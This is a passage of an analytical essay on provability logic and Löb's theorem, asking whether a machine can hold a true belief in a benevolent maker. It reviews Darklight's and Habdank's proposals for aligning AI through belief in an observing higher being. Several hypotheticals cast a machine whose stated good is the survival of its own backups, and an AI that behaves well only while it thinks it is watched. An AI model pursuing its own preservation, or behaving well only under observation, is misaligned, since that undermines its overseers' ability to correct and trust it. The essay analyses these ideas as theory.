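Solovay proved that G contains exactly the patterns that a sound machine proves in every case, and that G* contains exactly the patterns that are true in every case. The same two logics apply to PA, ZF and any other sound machine of this kind. Both are decidable, meaning a program can work out whether any given pattern belongs to them. But Marchal notes that Russian logicians showed the corresponding logic is highly undecidable if the patterns may include "for every x".

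G* has to give up necessitation because the rule would make it inconsistent in four lines:

1. □⊥ → ⊥, by axiom T.
2. □(□⊥ → ⊥), from line 1 by necessitation.
3. □⊥, from line 2 by axiom L.
4. ⊥, from lines 1 and 3.

Necessitation means that the machine can prove everything the logic contains. This holds for G, which contains what the machine proves, but not for G*, which also contains truths that the machine cannot prove.

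Those missed truths include the machine's consistency, ¬□⊥, and its correctness, □p → p. They also include □□p → □p, which Marchal calls stability. It means that if the machine proves that it can prove p, then it can prove p. Another is ¬□¬□⊥, which means that the machine cannot prove its own consistency. This is true of any consistent machine, but no such machine can prove it about itself.

When a machine applies modus ponens to truths in the gap between G* and G, it gets only more truths in that gap. Suppose A and A → B are both in G* but not in G. Then B is in G*. If B were also in G, A → B would be in G too, which contradicts the assumption.

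Since G* is decidable, the machine can run a program that decides it and print every pattern in the gap, correctly labelled as true of any sound machine. But it cannot prove that it is sound itself.

### The guardian angel

Marchal calls G* the machine's "guardian angel" in honour of Judson Webb, who called Gödel's theorem the guardian angel of Church's thesis and of mechanism. Church's thesis is the claim that for every function a person could calculate by following rules, there is a computer program that calculates it. Alonzo Church proposed a definition to this effect, and the logician Stephen Kleene tried to refute it.

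Kleene imagined a list of all the functions that Church's notation could express, f0, f1, f2 and so on, and defined a new function g by

g(n) = fn(n) + 1.

Anyone can calculate g by following a rule, so if Church was right, g is on the list as some fk. But then g(k) = fk(k) + 1 = g(k) + 1, which no number satisfies. So g(k) has no value, and the program for g runs forever when started on k.

Church's thesis thus avoids Kleene's contradiction only because some programs never stop and no program can reliably tell which ones always do. If a complete theory could settle which programs always stop, a program could use it to remove the others from the list, and the contradiction would return. Incompleteness therefore follows from Church's thesis. Gödel had proved incompleteness without assuming the thesis, so Webb could count that result as independent support for it.

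Marchal takes the phrase from the theorem and applies it to the logic. In G*, the box stands for provability by the machine, so ¬□⊥ means that the machine is consistent. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's second theorem because the formula isn't about G* itself.

The image overstates what the logic shows, since G* is a list of formulas and does not protect anyone. Its axiom T, that whatever the machine proves is true, is an assumption. Marchal considers only sound machines, and he concedes that there is no constructive way to identify the sound ones among complicated machines. Axiom T is false for the consistent machine described in the previous sections, which is made by adding "PA proves a contradiction" to PA.

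### The One, the Intellect and the Soul

Plotinus, a third-century follower of Plato, taught that everything comes from three "hypostases", or fundamental things. The One is the source of the rest and beyond all description. Below it are the Intellect and the Soul. Marchal (2006), in *Arithmetical Plotinus*, a message to a mailing list, matches them with three formulas:

- the One is p, or truth;
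- the Intellect is □p, or what the machine can prove;
- the Soul is □p & p, or what the machine can prove and is also true.

A bare p can stand for truth because asserting "snow is white" is equivalent to asserting that "snow is white" is true. The formula for the Soul comes from Plato's *Theaetetus*, where one proposed definition of knowledge is true opinion. Because a machine can prove something false, Marchal treats □p as the machine's opinion and □p & p as its knowledge.

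The Intellect has an earthly version, G, and a divine one, G*. Marchal (2006) explains in a later message, *Hypostases*, that "divine" just means "true". The Soul has only one version. If one reads the box as "knows", meaning □p & p, the patterns that the machine can prove and the patterns that are true are the same, and they form the logic S4Grz.

For a sound machine, □p (its opinion) and □p & p (its knowledge) hold of exactly the same sentences, and G* contains their equivalence. The machine can't prove this equivalence in general, because that would give it □p → p for every p. It can prove (□p & p) → p for every p, but only because that is a tautology. So its opinion and its knowledge obey different laws from its own point of view.

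Alfred Tarski's theorem explains why the machine cannot define the One. Suppose its language had a formula True(x) for which it proved

True(the code of p) ↔ p

for every sentence p. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence k for which the machine proves k ↔ ¬True(the code of k). Together these give k ↔ ¬k, so the machine is inconsistent. It doesn't help to ask for less, say a formula that is in fact correct about every sentence even if the machine can't prove that it is. A sound machine's proof of k ↔ ¬True(the code of k) makes that equivalence true, so k would be true exactly if it were not. The language of arithmetic contains no such formula.

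The Soul is undefinable for a similar reason. Suppose a formula Knows(x) had two properties expected of knowledge: the machine proves "if I know p, then p" for every p, and whenever it proves p, it also proves that it knows p. Take a sentence k that the machine proves equivalent to "I don't know k".

1. If I know k, then k, by the first property.
2. If I know k, then not k, by the choice of k.
3. So I don't know k, from lines 1 and 2.
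4. So k, by the choice of k.
5. So I know k, from line 4 by the second property.

Lines 3 and 5 contradict each other. Provability avoids this contradiction because it lacks the first property, so the Intellect is the only one of the three that the machine can define. The machine can still write □p & p for any particular sentence p, but it has no single formula that expresses "x is the code of something I know" for an arbitrary number x.

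Some writers conclude from this that machines cannot know anything. Marchal answers that the argument shows only that arithmetic cannot define knowledge, whoever the knower is.

The machine can approximate truth using the partial truth definitions of the previous section, each of which covers sentences up to a fixed complexity. Marchal warns in *Hypostases* that a machine falls into error or inconsistency if it mistakes any approximation for the One. A designer could also add the word "true" to the machine's vocabulary, with axioms that make it correct for every sentence of the old language. But the machine would then have a larger language, whose truth it also could not define.

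This last point weakens the idea of an *ultimate* source. By Marchal's account, the One is arithmetical truth for PA and set-theoretical truth for ZF. A maker who reasons in ZF can easily define PA's One, so whether a truth can be named depends on the language used, and being unnameable does not make it ultimate. But being able to define this truth does not mean knowing all of it. In the discussion thread *Would math make God obsolete?*, Marchal remarks that even a theory as powerful as ZF can only scratch it.

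### Running a stronger reasoner without believing it

Because ZF proves PA sound, it also proves every statement about PA that follows a pattern in G*. Marchal describes this as a stronger machine proving the whole "theology" of a weaker one. PA can even confirm that such proofs exist. There is a definite proof in ZF that PA is consistent, and PA can check it line by line, so PA proves

□_ZF Con(PA).

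In *Arithmetical Plotinus*, Marchal adds that this happens "without conveying any persuasion". To reach Con(PA) itself, PA would also need

□_ZF Con(PA) → Con(PA),

which is trust in ZF on this one point, and the previous section's result about stronger makers rules out a proof of it in PA.

Terren Suydam, a member of the mailing list, suggested that a universal machine might get round this limit because it can run any program. It could run a stronger prover, wait for the proof of its own consistency and use the result. Marchal (2011) called it a good question and answered no. With enough patience, he wrote, he could emulate Einstein's brain, but that would not mean that he agreed with Einstein or even understood him. He compared the mistake to one he finds in John Searle's Chinese room argument. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese but produces fluent Chinese answers by following rules,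 and argued that running a program does not amount to understanding. Marchal thinks this confuses the man with the speaker he emulates.

Marchal calls computation absolute, because every universal machine can run every program, and proof relative, because what a machine proves depends on its axioms. The extreme case is Robinson arithmetic (RA), roughly PA without induction. RA is universal, so it can run PA, ZF or any other prover, but it is too weak to be Löbian. In a reply to John Clark, a persistent critic on the same list, Marchal (2017) pointed out that RA can prove that PA proves RA consistent, but cannot prove that RA is consistent.

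Suppose a maker gives its machine a perfect simulation of the maker's own mind, and the simulated maker sincerely concludes that it means the machine well. The machine has learned □_U b, where U is the maker's reasoning and b is the benevolence claim, but it has not learned b. Emulation does settle claims that the machine can check for itself. If the simulated maker announces the factors of a large number, the machine can multiply them, but it has no similar way to check the maker's good will.

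A machine can also go beyond its proofs. In *Hypostases*, Marchal writes that faith begins when a machine bets on its own G*. *The Amoeba's Secret* distinguishes two ways to do this. The machine can set an unproved statement aside with a question mark, or it can add the statement to its axioms. Adding it may make some proofs much shorter, but it also turns the machine into a different one. G and G* then apply to the new machine, which has its own unprovable truths.

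### Not knowing which machine one is

Paul Benacerraf reached a related limit in his reply to the philosopher John Lucas, who had argued that Gödel's theorem refutes mechanism. Lucas claimed that for any consistent machine there is a sentence the machine cannot prove but a human mind can see to be true. In *God, the Devil, and Godel* (1967), Benacerraf objected that the human can see this only by knowing that the machine is consistent, and that the machine itself can prove "if I am consistent, then this sentence is true". He then tried to build the best argument Lucas could have given.

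Take a person who can prove only true things.

1. The person's theorems are all true, so they and their logical consequences are consistent.
2. Line 1 was a proof, so the person can prove this. They can therefore also prove that any machine whose theorems all follow from their own is consistent.
3. Suppose that some machine W proves everything that follows from the person's theorems. Suppose the person can also prove that W contains basic arithmetic, and that all of W's theorems follow from their own.
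4. Then the person can prove Con(W).
5. W proves whatever the person proves, so W proves Con(W) and is inconsistent.
6. All of W's theorems follow from the person's, so the person's are inconsistent too, which contradicts line 1.

Lucas would conclude that no machine W can match the person. Benacerraf points out that the contradiction shows only that the suppositions in line 3 cannot all be true. The person may well be a machine whose program is too complicated for them to work out which machine it is. Line 4 depends on having the program, because Con(W) is a statement about W's code, and nobody can write that statement from W's output alone. Benacerraf writes that if he is a machine, his nature bars him from obeying Socrates' instruction to know himself. He adds that he could not identify a second copy of the same machine either.

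Marchal (2007), in *Penrose and algorithms*, endorses this conclusion and finds a forerunner in Emil Post. About ten years before Gödel's paper, Post concluded that a mathematician could not be a machine. He then withdrew this in favor of a weaker claim, that nobody can construct a machine that does all of their own thinking. Marchal considers even this too strong, because programs can reproduce their own code. A person who is a machine might therefore build their own double, but they could not also prove that it is a double.

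Benacerraf distrusted his own premises. In an appendix, he showed that the principle behind line 1, "whatever I can prove is true", by itself leads to a contradiction if the person can prove it and reason about their own proofs. The derivation is essentially the one given above for Knows(x). He hoped enough of the principle could be kept to save the argument, and left that question to another paper.

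PA suggests that a machine can still know its own code and that a particular maker wrote it. The formula □p describes PA's own program exactly, and someone could give a PA machine its source code without making it inconsistent. But PA cannot prove that the program is sound. Benacerraf's person is completely confident in their own proofs but has no usable description of the program that produces them. A reasoner cannot have both that confidence and such a description.

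### Whether truth can be benevolent

Tarski's theorem is about truth and does not show that truth is a creator. Marchal calls truth a creator on the grounds that a machine's whole history follows from arithmetic. But "follows from" describes a logical relation between statements, not an act of making, so Marchal is stipulating a use of the word "creator".

To call something benevolent is to make a claim about how it acts, and truth doesn't act. Suppose again that a machine's stated good is the survival of its backups. Whether the backups survive or someone erases them, the outcome is among the truths, but truth did not bring it about. Marchal accepts much of this. He stresses in *Arithmetical Plotinus* that the first God of Plotinus, unlike the Christian one, cannot be a thinker, and something that doesn't think can hardly wish anyone well. He also links the One with what Plato called the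 Good, but something can be good without treating anyone well.

He even finds a place for evil. PA proves

□⊥ ∨ ¬□¬□⊥,

or "either I prove a contradiction, or I cannot prove that I don't", which is Gödel's second theorem in another form. In *Hypostases*, he lets □⊥ stand loosely for death, madness or lies, and infers that evil belongs to the world of even an ideally correct machine. This is a metaphor, since nothing in the formula is about harm. If one accepts it anyway, the source of everything includes the machine's misfortunes on the same terms as its successes, which is closer to indifference than to good will.

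In another thread, *Atheism is wish fulfillment* (2013), Marchal called the personhood of God an open problem. He distinguished an outer God, which is "just" arithmetical truth and resembles the Tao, from an inner God that can be a person. The inner God is the knower, □p & p. For a sound machine, this knower knows exactly what the machine proves, so its good will towards the machine would be the machine's regard for itself and would not be evidence about a maker.

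Other members of the mailing list, the Everything List, objected to the vocabulary. In *Paper+Exercises+Naming Issue*, Meeker defined theism as belief in a single superhuman agent who created the world, cares how people behave and intervenes, and asked whether that was Marchal's theory. He returned to the point in *Do today's philosophers even think about the existence of God anymore?* (2014), saying that philosophers who debate God's existence do not mean the unprovable truths of arithmetic. Marchal asked how Meeker could know that, arguing that if mechanism and Christianity were both true, the dogmas of the Church might be among those truths. He doubted that they were, but said we don't know.

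The reply doesn't answer the objection. If a caring creator exists, then "a caring creator exists" is true, and perhaps no machine can prove it. But the creator would still be different from the truth about the creator, and Meeker's question was about the creator.

In an exchange with Clark, Marchal (2016) called his God a testable theory, because he derives physics from variants of □p and can compare the result with quantum mechanics. Clark complained that the derivation was full of pronouns with no clear referent, and had no patience with ancient Greek theology. Marchal replied that Clark himself held an ancient Greek's theology, Aristotle's, because he accepted only Aristotle's conception of God and appealed to primary matter to decide what is real. A successful test would support the derivation but not the choice of the word "God".

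Tom Caylor, whose questions prompted the *Hypostases* message, objected that even if the ultimate source includes an impersonal truth, it could also include a person. Marchal replied that arithmetical truth is not hypothetical for a machine as rich as ZF. This defends arithmetical truth well but doesn't answer Caylor's objection. It doesn't apply to ordinary makers either. A programmer is not the truth of arithmetic, and a machine with the right vocabulary can refer to a programmer by name or staff number. Tarski's theorem doesn't prevent the machine from expressing the claim that this programmer is benevolent.

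## The view that a machine can be given belief in a benevolent maker

A machine with the right vocabulary can state that its programmer is benevolent but may never find a proof. The programmer can supply one by adding the claim to the machine's axioms. Löb's theorem allows this but limits what the claim can imply. If it implied that everything the machine proves is true, the machine would be inconsistent. René Descartes wanted this kind of guarantee from God for his own reasoning.

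### The benevolence claim as an axiom

Let T be the machine's theory, b the benevolence claim, and T + b the theory with b added as an axiom. T + b proves b in one line, and it is consistent as long as T does not prove ¬b. If T + b proved a contradiction, we could turn that proof into one in T that starts by supposing b. T would then prove b → ⊥, which is ¬b.

This condition is easy to meet. If "benevolent" is a new word that appears in no other axiom, a consistent T cannot refute b. But then T + b proves nothing about the machine's backups that T didn't already prove. To make b useful, the designer has to add an axiom such as "if my maker is benevolent, my maker never deletes my backups", which also allows events to count against b.

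Suppose the machine adds its logs to its axioms, and the logs show that the maker deleted a backup. The axioms then contradict each other, so the machine proves every sentence in its language. A person would drop the belief, but a program that only adds axioms can't, so someone has to remove b. A cautious designer might leave b out from the start, since T + b proves p exactly when T proves b → p. The machine could then work out what follows if its maker is benevolent, and a log entry that contradicts b would not make its axioms inconsistent. But an agent that acts only on what it has proved would never act on these conditionals, because it can't prove b.

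The consistency of T + b is also no evidence that b is true. If T proves neither b nor ¬b, then T + ¬b is consistent too, and a maker could just as easily build a machine that is certain its maker is malicious. A machine may also never discover that its belief is false. If PA is consistent, the machine that wrongly believes PA inconsistent never derives a contradiction, and a machine that cannot observe its maker could hold a false b for just as long.

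### Blanket trust as an axiom

A designer may want the machine to accept whatever its maker proves, and not just the single sentence b. A PA machine cannot prove blanket trust in a maker who reasons in ZF, but the designer can install it. The new axioms are

□_ZF p → p,

one for each sentence p about whole numbers. (PA has no way to state p if p is about sets.) If everything ZF proves about whole numbers is true, then all the axioms of the enlarged machine are true, and no contradiction can follow from them.

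The trusting machine proves all of ZF's theorems about numbers. For any such theorem p, it can check the ZF proof line by line to establish □_ZF p, then use the new axiom to conclude p. It also proves Con(ZF), which ZF does not prove, because Con(ZF) is the instance of the axiom where p is ⊥, □_ZF ⊥ → ⊥. Mathematicians usually prove Con(ZF) by assuming that enormous infinite sets called large cardinals exist, but the trusting machine proves it from this one instance of the axiom.

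ZF comes close to proving its own consistency. As *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (2026) sets out, ZF proves for each number n that n does not code a contradiction in ZF. These proofs offer little reassurance, because ZF would prove the same statements even if it were inconsistent. If some n did code a contradiction, ZF would prove everything, including that n doesn't code one. The trusting machine has the single statement that no n codes a contradiction, which ZF lacks.

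Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, the notes for a university course, describes an endless tower of theories above any starting theory F. The next floor is F + Con(F), the one after that adds the consistency of F + Con(F), and so on. Each floor proves the one below it consistent, but not itself. The trusting machine proves that every finite floor of the tower above ZF is consistent. For ZF + Con(ZF), the argument is:

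1. Con(ZF), as above.
2. □_ZF ¬Con(ZF) → ¬Con(ZF), by trust in ZF.
3. ¬□_ZF ¬Con(ZF), from lines 1 and 2.

Line 3 means that ZF does not refute Con(ZF), so ZF + Con(ZF) is consistent. The same three steps then work for the next theory and each one after it.

This doesn't contradict the earlier result about stronger makers, which applies only to a maker who proves everything the machine proves. Here the maker doesn't, because ZF cannot prove Con(ZF). The designer made the machine stronger than the maker in arithmetic by installing the trust. As a result, a maker who reasons in ZF can no longer prove the machine consistent. ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, the trusting machine is too. A proof in ZF that the machine is consistent would therefore give a proof in ZF of ZF's own consistency.

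The maker could match the machine by also assuming that ZF is sound. *Predicativity through transfinite reflection* notes that adding a consistent theory's soundness schema to it always gives a properly stronger theory. The maker would then be using a theory stronger than ZF, and the machine's axioms would cover only ZF.

A designer who wants a machine to trust a stronger maker has to add a separate axiom for that, because an axiom that the machine itself is consistent isn't enough. Aaronson asks students whether PA can at least prove that if PA is consistent, then ZF is too. It can't, because ZF proves everything that PA proves and also proves that PA is consistent. ZF would then prove its own consistency, which it can't do if it is consistent.

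### A consistent maker who is wrong

Blanket trust is more dangerous to install than b. Imagine a maker U who accepts ZF and also believes, wrongly, that ZF proves a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, so is U. But a PA machine with blanket trust in U for sentences about numbers proves each of the following:

1. ZF is inconsistent, because U proves it.
2. U is consistent, by trust in U for the sentence ⊥.
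3. ZF is consistent, from line 2, because U includes ZF.

Lines 1 and 3 contradict each other, so the machine that trusts the maker proves every statement, even though the maker can reason forever without a contradiction.

The machine can avoid this by trusting its maker only about claims that something never happens. An example is "this program never deletes a backup", understood as a claim about every step of a computation. If the claim is false, some step is a counterexample, and any reasoner with enough arithmetic can check that step and refute the claim. So if U is consistent and proves the claim, the claim is true. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) gives the general result that the soundness schema restricted to simple universal claims of this kind is equivalent to a statement of consistency. Giving the machine this limited trust in U therefore amounts to adding Con(U)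 as an axiom. Con(U) is true for any consistent maker, even one who is wrong about ZF, so adding it cannot make a sound machine inconsistent.

The restriction excludes claims that something will eventually happen, such as "The maker will eventually restore the backups", because a consistent maker can prove such a claim even when it is false. The limited trust covers many promises not to do harm, provided the description of the program is accurate, but it doesn't cover promises to help.

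### The guarantee Descartes wanted

Descartes hoped for a guarantee that his reasoning was reliable. *The Cartesian Circle*, a set of extracts from Descartes and his critics, includes the passage from the *Meditations* where he worries that a God could have made him err even in adding two and three. He later concludes that God exists and is not a deceiver, and infers that whatever he clearly and distinctly perceives is true.

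We can translate this for a machine by reading "clearly and distinctly perceives" as "proves". The translation is loose, since Descartes had no fixed list of axioms in mind. It applies to him only if his reasoning follows rules he could write down and reason about.

A weaker version of the guarantee works. Suppose b implies only Con(T), the consistency of the machine before b was added. Then T + b proves Con(T), just as F + Con(F) proves F consistent. If T is sound and b is true, T + b is also sound.

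But Descartes needed more, because he wanted to rely on his reasoning while believing in God. For the machine, b would have to imply the consistency of T + b. Since T + b is inconsistent exactly when T proves ¬b, the statement Con(T + b) is the same as ¬□¬b, with the box standing for provability in T. If T proves that b implies this, it proves each of these:

1. b → ¬□¬b, by assumption.
2. □¬b → ¬b, from line 1 by contraposition.
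3. ¬b, from line 2 by Löb's theorem.

So the machine refutes its maker's benevolence before anyone adds b, and adding b makes it inconsistent.

Aaronson derives Löb's theorem from Gödel's by essentially the same steps in another order. Suppose ZF proves □R → R for some sentence R. Then ZF + ¬R proves that R has no proof in ZF. In other words, ZF + ¬R proves its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, it is therefore inconsistent, so ZF proves R. With ¬b for R and T for ZF, this is the argument against the guarantee. According to *Theorems of Tarski's Undefinability and Godel's Second Incompleteness* (2015), the classical proof of Gödel's theorem also becomes a proof of Löb's if one replaces the contradiction with an arbitrary sentence.

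This can go wrong even if nobody installs b. Suppose an engineer adds only a reassuring conditional, "if my maker is benevolent, then I would remain consistent if I believed it". If "I" refers to the machine with this conditional included, the machine proves that its maker is not benevolent. By contrast, adding □b → b in the first section made the machine believe b.

The disbelieving machine can be consistent and still be wrong. Suppose b means only that the maker guards the backups, and the maker does guard them. Then b is true, but the machine proves ¬b, so adding b would make it inconsistent. The engineer's conditional is therefore false, and no maker could have made it true by behaving better.

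### The circle and the memory of proofs

Antoine Arnauld raised a different objection in 1641, which *The Cartesian Circle* also reprints. He objected that Descartes relies on God's existence to be sure that clear perceptions are true, but relies on clear perception to be sure that God exists. Since this objection concerns the source of the belief, a designer could meet it by making b an axiom, which needs no argument from clear perception. The derivation above would be unaffected, because it depends on b's content and not on how the machine came to believe it.

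Descartes replied that he doesn't need a guarantee for what he perceives clearly at the moment, only for conclusions he remembers proving when he no longer has the proof in mind. A machine could be in this position if it kept a list of the sentences it had proved and threw the proofs away. The loss isn't serious if the list is accurate, because every sentence on it then has a proof, and the machine can search until it finds one.

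The machine lacks a general rule that whatever appears on the list is true. Descartes wanted such a rule to cover everything he remembered having demonstrated. For a machine that already believes in its maker, the rule is the soundness schema for its own proofs, and by Löb's theorem, a machine that has this schema can prove every sentence.

The believing machine can still check a good deal without relying on its maker. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* shows that ZF, like PA, proves each finite part of itself consistent, and that the same holds for any stronger theory in the same language whose axioms a program can list. This applies to ZF + b if b describes the maker as a program, because b can then be stated in the language of set theory. The machine can therefore show that its belief is compatible with the first million axioms of ZF, but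 it cannot show that the belief is compatible with all of them at once.

A maker could also issue a second guarantee, c, that T + b is consistent. T + b + c then proves that T + b is consistent, but does not prove its own consistency. A third guarantee would cover T + b + c, and so on up Aaronson's tower, but each guarantee can cover only the machine as it was before it believed that guarantee.

### Two proposals for AI systems

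At least two writers have proposed giving AI systems a belief in a powerful being above them. Neither asks the AI to believe that this being guarantees its reasoning, so the argument against Descartes's guarantee doesn't apply. The difficulties with their proposals are whether the belief is true and whether it would last.

*The Alpha Omega Theorem*, a forum essay by a writer who posts as Darklight, is an informal argument despite its title. Darklight asks a future superintelligence, the Beta Omega, to consider that an older one, the Alpha Omega, may already dominate the universe and be benevolent. In the weak version of the argument, this has a probability above zero, and in the strong version it is more likely than not. Darklight concludes that the Beta Omega should adopt goals compatible with the Alpha Omega's, since opposing it would be futile.

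Darklight defends the three assumptions separately, arguing first that the Beta Omega is unlikely to be the first superintelligence anywhere. An earlier one would have a head start, or might be running the simulation the Beta Omega lives in. As for benevolence, a being that powerful has let humans exist, so humans probably serve its purposes in some way, though Darklight concedes that this falls well short of perfect goodness.

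In *Why there is hope for an alignment solution*, a restatement posted in January 2024, Darklight suggests that an Alpha Omega could already exist as aliens, time travellers or the operators of a simulation. If each possibility has a 50% chance and the three are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 87.5%. The 50% figures are only illustrative. Even if one accepts them, 87.5% is the chance that such beings exist, whether or not they are kind.

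Habdank (2026), in *A testable framework for AI alignment*, proposes a more detailed worldview called Simulation Theology. It is modelled on robot training, in which engineers run thousands of simulated robots in parallel, use their combined experience to improve one shared network, and then put that network into a physical body. In Simulation Theology, our universe is such a training run, each human life is one trial, and the being in charge, the "Higher-Level Optimizer", wants a trained humanity that it can use elsewhere. An AI is a by-product that cannot leave the simulation. If it harms humanity, or makes human lives uniform or unfree, it spoils the training data and risks ending the run that its own existence depends on.

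Habdank takes the idea partly from psychological research in which people with psychopathic traits behave better if they believe that a God sees everything they do and will hold them to account. He argues that ordinary training and monitoring produce good behaviour only while an AI thinks someone is watching, and that an AI with this worldview would always think it was being watched.

### What the proposals assume about good will

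Neither proposal gives the machine a belief in b as this report defines it, because neither creator is assumed to care about the machine. Darklight's Alpha Omega is benevolent towards humans, and the new AI complies to avoid defeat. Habdank's Optimizer isn't assumed to be kind even to humans. In Habdank's revision from later in 2026, the Optimizer may tolerate some harm to them, and it promises the AI only that the run will continue. If the machine's stated good is its own survival, it can conclude at most that its maker's conduct will probably serve that good while humanity remains useful.

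Darklight's evidence for benevolence is also thin. A commenter on *The Alpha Omega Theorem* objected that if humans exist because the Alpha Omega wants them to, then by the same reasoning humans are miserable because it wants that too, and nobody should make them happier. Darklight replied that life expectancy and other measures of well-being have been rising, and that this trend is a clue to the Alpha Omega's aims. But the Alpha Omega may have nothing to do with the trend. Another commenter pointed out that if no superintelligence is active in our part of the galaxy, we have no evidence about the Alpha Omega's values.

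In the 2024 restatement, Darklight adds an argument from game theory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose over many rounds whether to cooperate or exploit each other. A program called Tit-for-Tat won well-known tournaments of this game by cooperating first and then copying its opponent's last move. Darklight infers that advanced civilisations would open with cooperation. He concedes that the argument fails if one side can destroy the other with its first move, which is roughly the position of a maker who can switch its machine off. He therefore suggests that powerful beings treat the weak well as a signal to other powerful beings who may be watching. The maker's good will then depends on its belief in an observer at least as powerful as itself.

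Some commenters thought that even a tiny chance that the world is a test of how an AI treats its creators might be enough to make sparing humans worthwhile, since humans are made of few atoms. One guessed that an AI built to make paperclips might spend 1% of its resources on human goals for this reason. Another suggested that the simulators might instead want a paperclip-maker that human moral arguments do not sway. The AI would have to consider that small chance too, and the argument does not show which chance is larger.

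### Whether the belief would be honest and whether it would last

Neither proposal has any test results. Habdank says so explicitly, although the first version of his paper called the resulting alignment "unbreakable". The revision sets out an experiment with nine versions of the same model. One gets no further training, one gets the full worldview, and others get only part of it, such as a threat of shutdown or the belief in an all-seeing observer. Another learns an equally elaborate cosmology unrelated to good behaviour, and another learns the same rules of conduct without any story behind them. If the irrelevant cosmology or the plain rules worked as well as the full worldview, the theology would be unnecessary. A good result would show that the belief changes behaviour, but would not make the belief more likely to be true.

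One objection is that installing such a belief means lying to the machine. Habdank answers with four conditions. The worldview must contradict no observed fact, the AI must hold it as an open hypothesis with a suitable degree of confidence, the AI must tell users who ask that the worldview was constructed, and the designers must publish what they taught it. These conditions would rule out most deception, but the first is close to the condition that makes T + b consistent, and rival beliefs can meet it equally well. One such belief is that the world is a simulation whose owner is waiting for machines to replace humanity. A commenter on Darklight's restatement raised a version of this worry, asking whether the Alpha Omega might regard humans as the latest dinosaurs.

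Habdank recognises that the training method could instil a harmful worldview, and that people might pretend to speak for the Optimizer. His safeguard is that no message from the Optimizer, real or forged, may authorise an action that the AI would not otherwise take. In the terms used here, the AI believes something about its maker's interests without placing blanket trust in its maker's statements.

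The AI might also lose the belief on reflection. A theorem-prover keeps its axioms, but Habdank's AI is meant to hold the worldview with a degree of confidence that can fall. His condition for deterrence is pqL > G, where G is the gain from a harmful act, L is the loss it risks, and p and q are probabilities that include the AI's confidence in the worldview. Halving that confidence halves the largest gain that the threat can outweigh. Habdank adds that the AI might conclude that its designers deceived it, and he would keep monitoring and other controls in place. He also argues that an AI which acted on the worldview would lose little if it were false, because it mostly demands ordinary decency.

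His experiment would check that the AI's confidence holds up under rhetorical pressure that brings no new evidence. This is hard to reconcile with holding the worldview as an open hypothesis. An AI can learn from an argument alone, for instance, that a hostile creator would explain the same observations just as well. It should then lower its confidence that its creator is benevolent, even though it has observed nothing new.

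## The view that trust between machine and maker can make itself true

A designer can give a machine the belief b directly by adding b to its axioms. Löb's theorem also allows an indirect method, in which the designer adds only the claim that b is true if the machine believes it, and the machine then derives b itself. Whether b is true depends on the maker, and some makers respond to what their machines believe. With such a maker, the machine's trust can help make that trust correct.

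### The student and the priestess

Marchal illustrates the mechanism with a story set on Smullyan's island of truthful knights and lying knaves. A student is anxious about an exam. His teacher tells him that he lacks only confidence, and that if he believed he would succeed, he would. The student trusts his teacher completely but still doesn't believe he will succeed. The teacher sends him to the island to see a priestess who specialises in raising people's confidence. She tells him, "if you ever believe I am a knight then you will succeed."

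At first this makes the student desperate, because he has no more reason to believe the priestess than to believe in himself. Then he thinks about it again. He is a type 4 reasoner, so he knows how his own beliefs work, and he argues as follows:

1. Suppose I come to believe that she is a knight. Then I will believe what she said, which is that if I believe she is a knight, I will succeed.
2. I will also believe that I believe she is a knight.
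3. So I will believe that I will succeed.
4. By my teacher's advice, I will then succeed.
5. So if I ever believe she is a knight, I will succeed. That is exactly what she said, so she is a knight.
6. Now I do believe she is a knight, so by line 5 I will succeed.

The student goes home believing in his success, and if his teacher was right, he passes.

The priestess's remark gave the student a sentence k equivalent to □k → s, where s is "the student will succeed", but no information about the exam. A machine with enough arithmetic doesn't need the island, because it can get such a sentence from the diagonal lemma. The student's argument is then the proof of Löb's theorem in words.

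The result depends on whether the teacher's advice is true. Suppose the teacher gives the same advice to two students, one who knows the material but panics and one who has never opened the book. Both go through the six steps and become confident, but only the first passes. The advice was false for the second student, but he could not have discovered this from his reasoning.

### Teaching a machine that its maker is good

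The same happens with b in place of s. The careful engineer in the first section gave a machine only the conditional □b → b, and the machine proved b without having observed anything about its maker. *Lobian Machine* (Marchal, 2005), which uses Santa Claus as its example, describes such machines as "vulnerable" to a kind of placebo effect.

The comparison with a placebo fits the student better than it fits Santa Claus. An inert pill can help a patient because expectations affect how people feel, and confidence can help a student in an exam for similar reasons, but believing in Santa Claus does not make him exist.

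The engineer's axiom, □b → b, is no safer to install than b itself, even though it is conditional on the machine finding a proof of b. Once the machine has the axiom, it does find a proof, so □b is true, and □b → b is then true exactly when b is. To know whether the axiom is safe to install, the engineer has to find out whether the maker is good.

The situation changes if what the maker does really depends on what the machine concludes. Let b be the statement that the backups will survive the year, and suppose the maker runs a script that searches the machine's output and pays for another year of storage if it finds b there. The script is good evidence for □b → b, and the machine can read it and work out □b → b for itself. The machine then proves b, the script finds the proof and pays for the storage, and the backups survive.

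The same method can produce distrust. Suppose a maker's script deletes the backups of any machine that proves they will not survive. A machine that derives □¬b → ¬b from this script proves ¬b by Löb's theorem, and the script deletes the backups. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb*, a forum essay, calls such outcomes "self-fulfilling doom" and recommends that an agent act on a belief in x only where x is worth having. A maker cannot truthfully give a sound machine both □b → b and □¬b → ¬b, because the machine would prove both b and ¬b.

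### Two programs that look for proof of cooperation

Game theorists have studied a case where each side's conduct depends on what it can prove about the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) uses a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so the standard prediction is that both defect.

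In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014), the players are programs that can read each other's source code before choosing. Earlier writers had found that a program does well in this setting if it cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against every other program. No opponent can exploit it by defecting while it cooperates. But if someone adds a comment to one copy's code, the two programs defect against each other. Another idea is for each program to simulate the other and copy what it does, but then each simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes.

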